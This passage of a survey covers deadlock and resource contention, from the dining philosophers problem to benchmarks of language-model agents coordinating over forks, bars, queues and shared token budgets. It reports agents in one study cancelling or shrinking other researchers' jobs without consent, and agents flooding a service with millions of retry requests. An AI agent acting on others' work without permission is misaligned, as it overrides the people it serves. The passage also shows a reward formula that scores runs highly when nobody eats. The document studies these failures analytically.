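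The paper suggests detecting stuck robots and temporarily making their choices more random, or sending them along the most direct path. Randomness could break a livelock, but it can't free robots that have no legal move. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) instead uses a conventional planner for the robots around a deadlock. In 100 trials each with four, six and eight robots at a short bottleneck, this consistently raised the share of runs in which all the robots reached their goals.

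## The dining philosophers, in theory and with language models

A robot in a corridor holds one square while it asks for the next. Many programs similarly need several resources at once but get them one at a time. The dining philosophers problem is the classic model of this situation. Dijkstra (1971), in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, describes five philosophers who do nothing but think and eat. They sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both of the nearest forks to eat the spaghetti, so neighbours can't eat at the same time.

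Number the philosophers and the forks from 0 to 4. Philosopher 0 has fork 0 on the left and fork 1 on the right, and so on around the table, so philosopher 4 has fork 4 on the left and fork 0 on the right. The obvious program is to take the left fork as soon as it is free, then the right one, then eat and put both down. If all five get hungry together, each takes the left fork:

| Philosopher | Holds | Waits for | Holder of that fork |
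|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fork 0 | Fork 1 | Philosopher 1 |
| 1 | Fork 1 | Fork 2 | Philosopher 2 |
| 2 | Fork 2 | Fork 3 | Philosopher 3 |
| 3 | Fork 3 | Fork 4 | Philosopher 4 |
| 4 | Fork 4 | Fork 0 | Philosopher 0 |

All four conditions for deadlock hold. Only one philosopher can use a fork at a time. Each keeps the left fork while waiting for the right one. Nobody can take a fork from another philosopher. Each philosopher is waiting for the next, all the way around the table. No two philosophers asked for the same fork at the same moment, so the deadlock would form under any rule for handling simultaneous requests.

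### Taking both forks at once

In Dijkstra's solution, a hungry philosopher waits without holding a fork until neither neighbour is eating, then picks up both together. Philosophers who finish a meal check whether either neighbour can now start. Deadlock requires philosophers to hold one fork while waiting for the other, which this solution prevents.

It can still starve someone. Suppose philosopher 1 is hungry, and philosophers 0 and 2, who don't sit next to each other, eat overlapping meals. If each starts a new meal before the other finishes, philosopher 1's two forks are never free at the same time. Dijkstra calls this a conspiracy of the two neighbours and suggests adding a "very hungry" state to prevent it.

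### A fixed order for the forks

Havender's rule of requesting resources in ascending order works here too. If the forks are numbered in sequence around the table, philosophers 0 to 3 still take the left fork first, and only philosopher 4 must reverse the order, taking fork 0 on the right before fork 4 on the left.

A circular wait can't happen if at least one philosopher picks up the left fork first and at least one picks up the right fork first. Only two people can reach each fork, so a circular wait has to include the whole table, with everyone holding the fork on the same side.

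In a later note, *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, Dijkstra shows that the order also prevents starvation. Suppose a philosopher waits forever for some fork. The neighbour who keeps it must also be waiting forever, for a fork with a higher number. Whoever has that fork must be waiting for an even higher one, and so on. Since the numbers run out, no one can wait forever. The argument assumes that when someone puts down a fork, the others who want it eventually get a turn.

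Dijkstra calls the trick "ugly" because the numbering is arbitrary, and accepts it only if philosophers rarely have to wait and never wait long. Otherwise, many philosophers can hold forks they can't yet use. If philosopher 3 is eating, philosophers 0, 1 and 2 can each be holding a left fork and waiting for the next one, while philosopher 4 waits for fork 0. Only one philosopher is then eating, although the table has enough forks for two. Agents must also know in advance what they will need, because an agent that has fork 4 and then finds that it needs fork 2 must put down fork 4 before picking up fork 2.

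### Flipping a coin

The fork order treats philosopher 4 differently from the rest. In *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, Lehmann and Rabin (1981) prove that no deterministic program can guarantee that anyone eats if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, have no central memory and communicate only through the forks and variables they share with their neighbours.

Their proof extends the earlier argument about identical agents to agents that act one after another. A scheduler goes around the table and lets each philosopher take one small action. If everyone was in the same state before the round, everyone is in the same state after it. Suppose the program makes philosophers put down the left fork if they find the right one taken. In one round they all take the left fork, in the next they all find the right one taken, and in the third they all put the left one down. In the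 terms used here this is a livelock, but Lehmann and Rabin use "deadlock" whenever someone is hungry and nobody ever eats again.

Their solution is to let chance decide which fork comes first:

1. Flip a coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until that fork is free and take it.
3. If the other fork is free, take it and eat. If not, put down the first fork and return to step 1.

Step 3 removes the condition of holding while waiting, and the coin stops the philosophers from repeating the same moves forever. Eventually, one philosopher will choose left while the neighbour on the right chooses right. Only these two can reach the fork between them, and it is the second choice of both, so the first to try for it is likely to find it free.

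Lehmann and Rabin prove that, with probability 1, some philosopher will always eat again, even if an adversary decides who acts next and knows the result of every past coin flip. But such an adversary can starve all but one of the philosophers.

They therefore add a courtesy rule. Philosophers signal when they are hungry, and each fork has a record of which neighbour ate with it last. A philosopher may not take a fork as their first if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and the philosopher was the last of the two to eat with it. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats, with probability 1.

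PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for a program that checks probabilistic systems, gives a bound on the time until somebody eats, which Lynch, Saias and Segala proved for the version without courtesy. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for a chance to act, somebody eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. Repeating the argument shows that the average wait for someone's next meal is at most 104 units.

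Lehmann and Rabin's two algorithms depend on the round table. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, show that both fail when philosophers and forks can be connected in any pattern. They propose that philosophers instead give the forks random priorities, which creates an order without anyone assigning one.

### Clean and dirty forks

*The Drinking Philosophers Problem* (Chandy and Misra, 1984) gives a solution that uses neither coin flips nor permanent ranks. A fork becomes dirty when someone eats with it. A philosopher who isn't eating must give up a dirty fork when a neighbour asks for it, and cleans it before passing it on. A philosopher with a clean fork may keep it until after their next meal.

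The state of the forks therefore shows who has priority. Someone who has just eaten has only dirty forks and ranks below both neighbours. A circle of priorities can't pass through a philosopher who ranks above nobody, so eating can't create one, and if there is no circle at the start, none ever forms. Hungry philosophers move up as others eat, until they rank above both neighbours and get their turn, so nobody starves.

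Suppose all the forks start dirty. Philosopher 1 has forks 1 and 2, philosopher 3 has fork 3, and philosopher 4 has forks 4 and 0. If everyone is always hungry and all meals take equally long, philosophers 0 and 2 eat first, followed by 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 0, then 4 and 1. Each philosopher eats twice in five rounds, and no schedule could fit more meals into those rounds.

The philosophers here all follow the same rules without using chance, which doesn't contradict Lehmann and Rabin's proof because the forks start in an uneven arrangement. The starting arrangement also affects how many philosophers can eat at once. If philosopher 0 starts with forks 0 and 1, and philosophers 1, 2 and 3 start with forks 2, 3 and 4 respectively, only one philosopher ever eats at a time.

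| Cure | Condition it removes | Does every hungry philosopher eat? |
|---|---|---|
| Take both forks at once | Holding while waiting | No |
| Number the forks, or have one philosopher reach the other way | Circular wait | Yes, if everyone waiting for a fork eventually gets a turn |
| Flip coins | Holding while waiting | Only with the rule of courtesy |
| Pass dirty forks on request | Circular wait | Yes |

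### Language models at the table

All these cures require someone to program the philosophers. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests what language models do without a program. In most of the tests, five copies of one model play the philosophers, and each chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. Each copy sees only its own state and whether the forks beside it are free. A philosopher with both forks eats for one step, puts them down and is hungry again. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

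The table shows results without messages, from 20 runs per test for the first three models and 30 for the others.

| Model | Deadlock, all acting at once | Meals per step, all acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |
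| Random play | 13% | 0.303 | 0% |

When the models acted simultaneously, every one of them deadlocked more often than random play did. The meals-per-step score overstates how well some models did, because the benchmark divides meals by the number of steps before the run ended. A run that deadlocks after three meals in six steps scores 0.5, the same as a full 30-step run with fifteen meals.

One transcript shows how the deadlocks happen. In a game with three philosophers, all three copies of GPT-5.2 chose to follow a "consistent order" by taking the right fork first. This seems to be a mistaken version of the textbook solution, which requires an order on the forks themselves. When every philosopher takes the right fork first, each one holds a different fork and waits for a neighbor to release the other.

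With three philosophers, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95 percent of runs. Smaller tables deadlock more often because fewer philosophers have to make the same choice. If each philosopher independently reaches for the usual side 80 percent of the time, all of them do so in 51 percent of cases at a table of three, 33 percent at a table of five and 11 percent at a table of ten.

Philosophers who take turns can see which forks their neighbours already hold. They can never deadlock if each takes a first fork only when both are free, because the last philosopher to reach for a first fork would find the other already in a neighbour's hand. This rule doesn't protect them when all five act at once, because they can all see two free forks and each take one.

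Even so, Claude and Grok often failed when taking turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a tendency to wait by default. Taking turns also reduced GPT-5.2's meals per step from 0.446 to 0.115, probably largely because only one philosopher acts in each step.

### What helped Gemini

Hasan and BusiReddyGari looked for ways to prevent deadlock by changing the instructions and communication for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. The fairness score in this table is based on the Gini coefficient and equals 1 when all philosophers eat equally often.

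| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 | 0.83 |
| Rules only, with no request to coordinate | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.141 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 | 0.64 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 | 0.62 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before acting | 0% | 0.275 | 0.51 |
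| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 | 0.41 |
| Ten philosophers | 10% | 1.111 | 0.66 |

A single round of messages made little difference to Gemini but raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25 to 65 percent. Messages arrived one step late, after the sender had already acted, and only 29 to 44 percent of actions matched what the philosophers had said they would do. With three rounds, philosophers could answer each other before anyone moved. The extra rounds take time that meals per step doesn't measure, since each round requires another model call for each philosopher.

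Letting philosophers remember the last three or five steps didn't help, with deadlock rates of 85 and 90 percent.

Advice to wait sometimes prevented deadlock but left the forks idle. With this advice, the philosophers ate about 8 meals in 30 steps, compared with about 17 after three rounds of messages and 22 with the rule about forks. They also ate fewer meals per step than they did with random play.

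### Two philosophers who never eat

The fork rule produced the most meals, but its fairness score was the lowest in the table. Even-numbered philosophers had to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This mix of directions makes a circular wait impossible. But if several philosophers reach for the same fork at once, the benchmark gives it to the one with the lowest number. The first four steps go as follows:

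| Step | Philosopher 0 | Philosopher 1 | Philosopher 2 | Philosopher 3 | Philosopher 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes fork 1 | Wants fork 1 | Takes fork 3 | Wants fork 3 | Takes fork 0 |
| 2 | Wants fork 0 | Wants fork 1 | Takes fork 2 | Wants fork 3 | Takes fork 4 |
| 3 | Wants fork 0 | Wants fork 1 | Eats | Wants fork 3 | Eats |
| 4 | Takes fork 0 | Wants fork 1 | Takes fork 3 | Wants fork 3 | Wants fork 0 |

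Whenever philosopher 0 puts down fork 1, philosophers 0 and 1 both reach for it and philosopher 0 gets it. Philosophers 2 and 3 compete for fork 3 in the same way, and philosopher 2 gets it. If we continue the table to step 30, philosopher 2 eats ten meals, philosophers 0 and 4 eat six each, and philosophers 1 and 3 eat none. These numbers exactly match the reported total of 22 meals and fairness score of 0.409.

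Two of the five philosophers therefore starve, even though Dijkstra proved that this solution prevents starvation. He assumed in his proof that everyone waiting for a fork eventually gets a turn, which isn't true under the benchmark's collision rule.

The cancellation rule would make things worse, because philosophers 0 and 1 would cancel each other's requests for fork 1 at every step, and philosophers 2 and 3 would do the same with fork 3, so only philosopher 4 would ever eat. The fork rule would still prevent deadlock, but the other four would also need some form of back-off to eat.

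### What the benchmark counts as a deadlock

The benchmark ends a run as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork. By the definition used here, this is a deadlock only if no philosopher would let go, but any of them could release a fork at the next step. If five philosophers each chose at random among the four actions, with equal probability, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one did so. The models might also have recovered from some of these positions if the runs had continued.

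The benchmark also counts some timeouts as deadlocks, so it can record a deadlock when philosophers have waited too long but are not stuck in a circle. Some of Claude's failures when taking turns may be such timeouts.

The samples are small as well. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 16 percent, so the results don't show which of the successful fixes prevents deadlock best. They also don't show that the fixes would work equally well for other models.

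### A reward for not eating

In June 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari published a second study of the same problem with newer models, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. The philosophers take turns in a random order that changes every round. They can see who has the forks beside them, and eating is a separate action. Each run lasts five rounds, and each model played 30 runs at each table size.

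With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when taking turns in DPBench without messages. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but newer models still deadlock. These results also don't show how the newer models would do when all act at once.

The main subject of the study is how to score a run. Its reward is

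$$r = r_{\text{nd}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{thru}} - 0.3\,r_{\text{fair}} - 0.1\,r_{\text{idle}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{nd}}$ is 1 if the run ends without a deadlock and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{thru}}$ is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, $r_{\text{fair}}$ is the variance of the philosophers' meal counts, and $r_{\text{idle}}$ is the share of actions that are deliberate waits.

A run in which no philosopher eats earns a reward of 1.0 if there is no deadlock and nobody uses the waiting action. Philosophers can achieve this by picking up forks and putting them down again. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827 with five philosophers, none of whom ever ate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 1.0 in all of its tests because the software couldn't read any of its actions, so none were carried out.

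The formula even discourages the first few meals. Five philosophers have 25 turns in five rounds, so one meal adds $0.5 \times 1/25 = 0.02$. But it also makes the meal counts uneven, with a variance of 0.16, which costs 0.048. Here is the reward when no philosopher eats more than once, without deadlock or waiting:

| Philosophers who have eaten | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.968 |
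| 3 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 1.032 |
| 5 | 1.100 |

If only one, two or three philosophers have eaten, the group scores lower than if none had. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the most meals, about 2.6 per run. Those meals added an average of 0.053 to its reward, but the penalty for unevenness subtracted 0.063. The other three commercial models also lost more from unevenness than they gained from meals.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also used this reward to train Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning. At a table of five, the trained model deadlocked in 90 percent of runs, up from 87 percent before training, and ate about 6 meals in 30 runs, down from 15. Its average reward was also slightly lower, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. They evaluated only one training run and tried no other reward, so the poor result may have nothing to do with the reward formula.

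DPBench's fairness score has a similar weakness. Gemini got a perfect 1.00 in the test where it deadlocked every time and nobody ate.

### Does the protocol matter more than the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that the deadlocks don't come from a lack of reasoning ability, because the models could describe ways to avoid them. They recommend external mechanisms such as locks, arbiters or turn-taking. Gemini's results support the view that the protocol determines the outcome, since its deadlock rate fell from 90 percent to zero when it was told which fork to take first.

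That instruction gave Gemini the answer, but the advice to predict the neighbours' actions worked almost as well, although it didn't specify which fork to take. The advice did include waiting if everyone seemed likely to reach for a fork. Five philosophers who reasoned identically would then all have waited, so some variation in their choices must have helped.

The deadlock rate also depends on the model. Under identical rules and instructions, it ranged from 25 percent for GPT-5.2 (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 47 percent) to 90 percent for Gemini (74 to 97 percent), a difference too large to be chance.

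A larger experiment on shared work gives stronger evidence that the outcome depends on the model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in shared files. Some were told to form teams as they liked, some got a list of teams to form, and some had to take assignments from a chief executive. How the agents were organised had little effect, but the choice of model had a large one. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes and abandoned them. Those running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the shared code, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes in while working on the same files as others.

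The organisation charts in this experiment are much looser than a rule about which fork to take first, so a precise protocol might still have helped. Copies of one model also kept making the same choices. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their code branches the same name.

Precise protocols can bring back deadlock if they don't suit the agents. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two-phase locking, a standard database method, on ten tasks in which agents work on the same data or systems. An agent locks everything it reads or changes and holds the locks until it has finished. Several agents can lock the same item for reading, but an agent that wants to change it needs the item to itself. Two agents can therefore deadlock over a single file if both read it and each then waits for the other to release it before making a change.

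A database transaction holds its locks for milliseconds, but a language-model agent may hold them for minutes while it reasons. With two-phase locking, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4 percent faster than when they ran one after another. Without coordination, they were fast but passed only 13 percent of trials.

The standard solutions to deadlock are hard to apply to language model agents. An agent often finds out what it needs only as it works, so it can't request everything at once or in a fixed order. Taking its locks away doesn't undo changes it has already made to a live system.

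Lyu and colleagues instead fix an order among the agents at the start and let them all work without waiting. If one agent changes something that another has read, the system notifies that agent. The notified agent decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depend on it. The system undoes and reorders changes that were made in the wrong order. The result should be the same as if the agents had worked one at a time in the chosen order.

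This method was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with correctness within 5 percent. It depends on the model as well as the protocol, because an agent that wrongly dismisses a notification continues with outdated information. In 5 percent of trials with DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive model, agents misjudged whether a notification mattered.

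## Language-model agents sharing limited capacity

In the dining philosophers problem, only one philosopher can use a fork at a time, but several agents can share a power supply, a token budget or an online service until too many make requests. Some systems then fail for every agent, while others reject or delay only the excess ones.

### The El Farol problem

The classic model is named after a bar in Santa Fe. Arthur (1994) introduced it to economists in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*. In the version described in the online course Complexity Explorer, 100 people would like to go to the bar, but they enjoy the evening only if 60 or fewer turn up. They decide separately, based only on past attendance.

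A forecast that everyone shares can't be right. If all 100 people expect a crowd of 40, they all go, but if they all expect 80, nobody goes. People with different forecasts can do better. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes an example from Arthur in which 70 percent of forecasts stay above 60 for some time. Only about 30 people then show up, which discredits the high forecasts and supports the ones near 30.

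*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) models a bar that admits everyone. Each guest gains if the bar is uncrowded and loses if it is overcrowded. These payoffs are the same as those of the cancellation rule, except that the limit is 60 guests rather than one request.

### Small models and an unknown capacity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) put seven agents in a game of this kind. They ran on six small language models: GPT-2 (used by two agents), GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models and two OPT models. The resource could serve $C$ agents per round, with $C$ between 1 and 6. If at most $C$ agents requested it, each requester gained a point and each of the other agents lost one. If more than $C$ did, the system was overloaded and every request failed, so each requester lost a point and each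 of the other agents gained one.

The models only forecast demand. In each round, a program showed each model the recent numbers of requests and read off the probability it gave to each possible next number. The program knew the capacity, although the agents didn't, and added up the probabilities of all numbers up to $C$. The sum, $q$, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also had a disposition $p$ between 0 and 1, and requested the resource with probability

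$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

An agent with $p = 1$ follows its forecast, and one with $p = 0$ does the opposite.

In the simplest of five set-ups, each agent made a request with probability $C/7$. The other set-ups used identical or different models, sometimes with dispositions that changed in response to results. In the most elaborate, agents also joined "tribes" with similar dispositions. At capacities of 3 or less, the simplest agents overloaded the system least. At 4 or more, different models with changing dispositions did best, and their overload rate fell close to zero at high capacity. Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when capacity is below about half the number of agents and helps when it is above.

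The design explains much of this result. The dispositions started out evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they averaged one half. If all the models make the same forecast, the average probability of a request is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, whatever the forecast and whatever the capacity. The dispositions changed later, but in groups with tribes the number of requests stayed around 3 or 4 even when there was room for more. Seven fair coins would produce nearly the same pattern:

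| Capacity | Overload if each agent asks with probability $C/7$ | Overload if each agent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

At a capacity of 1, groups with tribes overloaded the system in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the 94 percent for fair coins. The fair coins overtook the other rule between capacities 3 and 4, just as the elaborate agents did. The experiment therefore mainly shows that agents should ask less often when capacity is lower. The simplest agents did so because the designer had set their request rate to match the capacity.

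In groups of 15 agents, tribes themselves lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 6 agents and raised it by 8.9 points when it could serve 10. The program, rather than the agents, created the tribes and moved agents between them according to their dispositions and a loyalty score. Johnson leaves open whether real devices would develop anything similar.

The paper also reports that some individuals profit greatly while the system fails, but it counts staying out of an overloaded system as a win. At a capacity of 1, tribal agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 percent of rounds, while the system avoided overload in only 8.5 percent. In most of their winning rounds, these agents therefore made no request and received no capacity.

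### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used the same payoffs with larger models in groups of three or four. Here the agents were told the group size and the capacity in the prompt. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Many agents also got a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic. The study included 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

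| Group | Agents | Capacity | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 4 | 2 | 72.5% |
| Smaller models | 4 | 2 | 53.8% |
| Random requests with probability $C/N$ | 4 | 2 | 31.3% |
| All optimists | 3 | 1 | 89% |
| All trend-followers | 3 | 1 | 81% |
| All contrarians | 3 | 1 | 70% |
| All risk-averse | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Random requests with probability $C/N$ | 3 | 1 | 25.9% |

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that more capable models do worse because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the personalities and the method of adding randomness may have differed between the two sets of runs. Personality had a large effect, since changing one or two sentences of the prompt moved the overload rate from 25 to 89 percent.

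The random baseline also matches average demand to capacity, whereas the prompt told the agents to maximise their own points. With four agents and room for two, each agent in the symmetric equilibrium of the points game asks about 65 percent of the time, which overloads the system in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8 percent is close to the rate expected from self-interested agents, so only the larger models' result needs another explanation.

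Even that figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The paper places 19 of 20 agents from four-agent runs of large models in a category whose members contributed to overloads in only 20.6 percent of rounds on average. An overload among four agents takes at least three requests. If the 72.5 percent comes from these runs, their average overload rate can't have been above about 64 percent.

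In the groups with a single personality, the overloads happened because the agents asked too often. Mori and Johnson attribute them to agents that reason alike and therefore act together, but the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. If three agents each ask independently 80 percent of the time for a resource that can serve only one, they will overload it in about 90 percent of rounds.

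A statistical procedure sorted 154 agents from all the runs into three categories by how they behaved. The subtitle calls this "tribalism", although most members of a category never played each other. One category, about a quarter of the agents, shows starvation. Its members requested capacity in only 20 percent of rounds on average, and their longest spells without success averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds.

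### Do better models crowd more?

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) give every agent the same prompt and vary only the model. Eleven agents play the minority game, gaining a point on the less crowded side and losing one on the other. Some run on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All the agents see which side won each of the last three rounds.

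| Agents running Pro | Average points per round, Pro | Average points per round, Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Eleven agents flipping fair coins would average −0.25. A group of Flash-Lite agents did about that well, and a group of Pro agents did worse. A single Pro agent had a small advantage over its rivals, but six Pro agents crowded onto the same side and lost to the weaker model.

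In this case the agents' choices really were correlated. If each of $N$ agents picks a side with probability $p$, and every pair of choices has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number who pick that side is

$$Np(1-p)\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right].$$

An average correlation of 0.16 among the 11 Pro agents was enough to multiply the variance by $1 + 10 \times 0.16 = 2.6$. Larger swings produce larger majorities, and every agent in the majority loses.

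Giving each agent a private random number didn't restore the Pro agents' advantage. The simplest way to use the number is to pick A when it is below one half and B when it is above. The Pro agents' choices matched this rule in 58 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had ignored the number. Chong and colleagues call the experiment a pilot, with one to three runs per setting and a single pair of models.

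The two frontier models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did well at choosing different actions in pairs, so capable models don't always crowd together. That success may not carry over to larger groups. The team also had 11 open-weight models play games with four to six agents, including one in which everyone's payoff falls as a resource gets busier. None of these models beat the equilibrium in that game when they had three actions to choose from. The team left the frontier models out of the larger games because of the cost.

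### Why copies of one model collide

Copies of a model have the same training, and if they also get the same prompt, little is left to make them choose differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by asking 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, any city, colour or positive number. The table shows how often two subjects gave the same answer.

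| | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward for giving different answers | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The models mostly interpreted the task correctly, and often favored an obscure answer in their written reasoning. But copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can find the same one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced the clashes but not to the human level. Having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, lowering agreement between copies to 12 percent. Telling models that they faced an identical copy made a difference of only 2 percentage points.

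Copies collide even when the possible answers are almost unlimited. Of 30 agents, 18 named their code branches "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" because they differ only in their context, their software and the underlying model. In another of its experiments, each agent in a group had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler, even though they could talk to each other.

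Johnson's paper concludes that a mixture of models increases overload when a resource is scarce, which appears to contradict this. But the "identical" agents it uses as a reference are the independent coins, which have no shared reasoning to make them act alike. A fairer comparison is between identical and different models that both have changing dispositions, and there diversity reduced overload when capacity was scarce. The identical models in that comparison overloaded the system more than any other group in the paper.

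Diversity among agents can raise the overload rate. Suppose seven identical copies always act alike and request a resource that can serve two agents at a time in 2/7 of rounds. They overload it 29 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for seven independent agents with the same request rate. But the copies never get to use the resource, because whenever one requests it, all seven do. The overload rate therefore means little without the number of requests served.

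### Services that refuse the excess

A system that accepts as many requests as it can and refuses the rest doesn't necessarily waste capacity when it is crowded, but it gives agents a reason to keep asking. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent requests for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

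These figures mostly reflect how fast the agents retried. At 30 requests a second, one program makes 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours, and ten programs make that many in just over two hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted without the excess requests, so we can't tell from this run how much capacity was lost. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that this depends on their instructions and their willingness to cooperate. If only one agent backs off, it may just leave more places for the others.

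Retries can also block a service if they all come at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which 100 requests switched simultaneously from one model provider to a backup with a limit of, for example, 15 requests a minute. The backup accepted a few, and the rest waited exactly two seconds before trying again together. Its limit never had time to reset, and the backup became unusable.

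The paper's remedy is to randomize the delays, as Ethernet does. The delays must also be long enough, because 100 programs that each retry every two seconds send 3,000 requests a minute, even if their retries are perfectly spread out.

A program between the agents and the provider can hold requests back instead. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the team built after running 11 coding agents on a single account. Connection failures ended three of the runs, each after about 45,000 tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. The team believes all 11 agents would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

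One program limits how many requests run at once and retries failed ones after random, lengthening delays. In simulations with 10 or more agents, it reduced the share of agents that failed from 72–100 percent to 0–18 percent. Limiting simultaneous requests without retrying wasn't enough, and in one scenario 82 percent of agents still failed. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the improvement largely shows that retrying at all helps.

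### Teams that share a budget

A shared budget can fail even when no request is refused. In the main experiment of *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that manages their computing jobs. The jobs all draw on one overnight token budget, which is too small to cover them all.

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes. If no agent intervenes, they all run at once and exhaust the budget after a little over five hours, when each researcher's work is about a third done. No job has finished, so nobody gets any results. If the agents instead kept the 40 jobs that one researcher needs for an important review (72 million tokens) and five of another's (27 million), and cancelled the rest, all 45 would finish.

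The system also has a limit of 400,000 tokens per minute. If the jobs together demand more, it divides the capacity in proportion to demand and interrupts work in progress. The jobs must then redo the interrupted work and pay for it again, which uses up the budget without producing results.

The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible, averaged over the scenarios.

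| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per researcher, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per researcher, without messages | 7% | 2% |

A smaller share of agents took any action as teams grew. From 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. When jobs run by themselves and somebody has to give some up, doing nothing is easiest for each agent but disastrous for the group. Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with acting late and, above all, with using tokens on jobs that never finished.

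Any agent could cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This makes sense when too many jobs are running, since cancelling almost any of them helps the others finish. However, the researchers whose jobs are cancelled may not agree that the result is better.

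### What a lead can and can't fix

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some tests only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size. In teams of four and eight, but not sixteen, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used also did better than the single agent serving everyone.

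The instructions explain part of that success. The lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent's instructions were "Do your best for everyone." The comparison with the leaderless team is more useful, though adding a lead gave the team both a decision-maker and a clearer goal.

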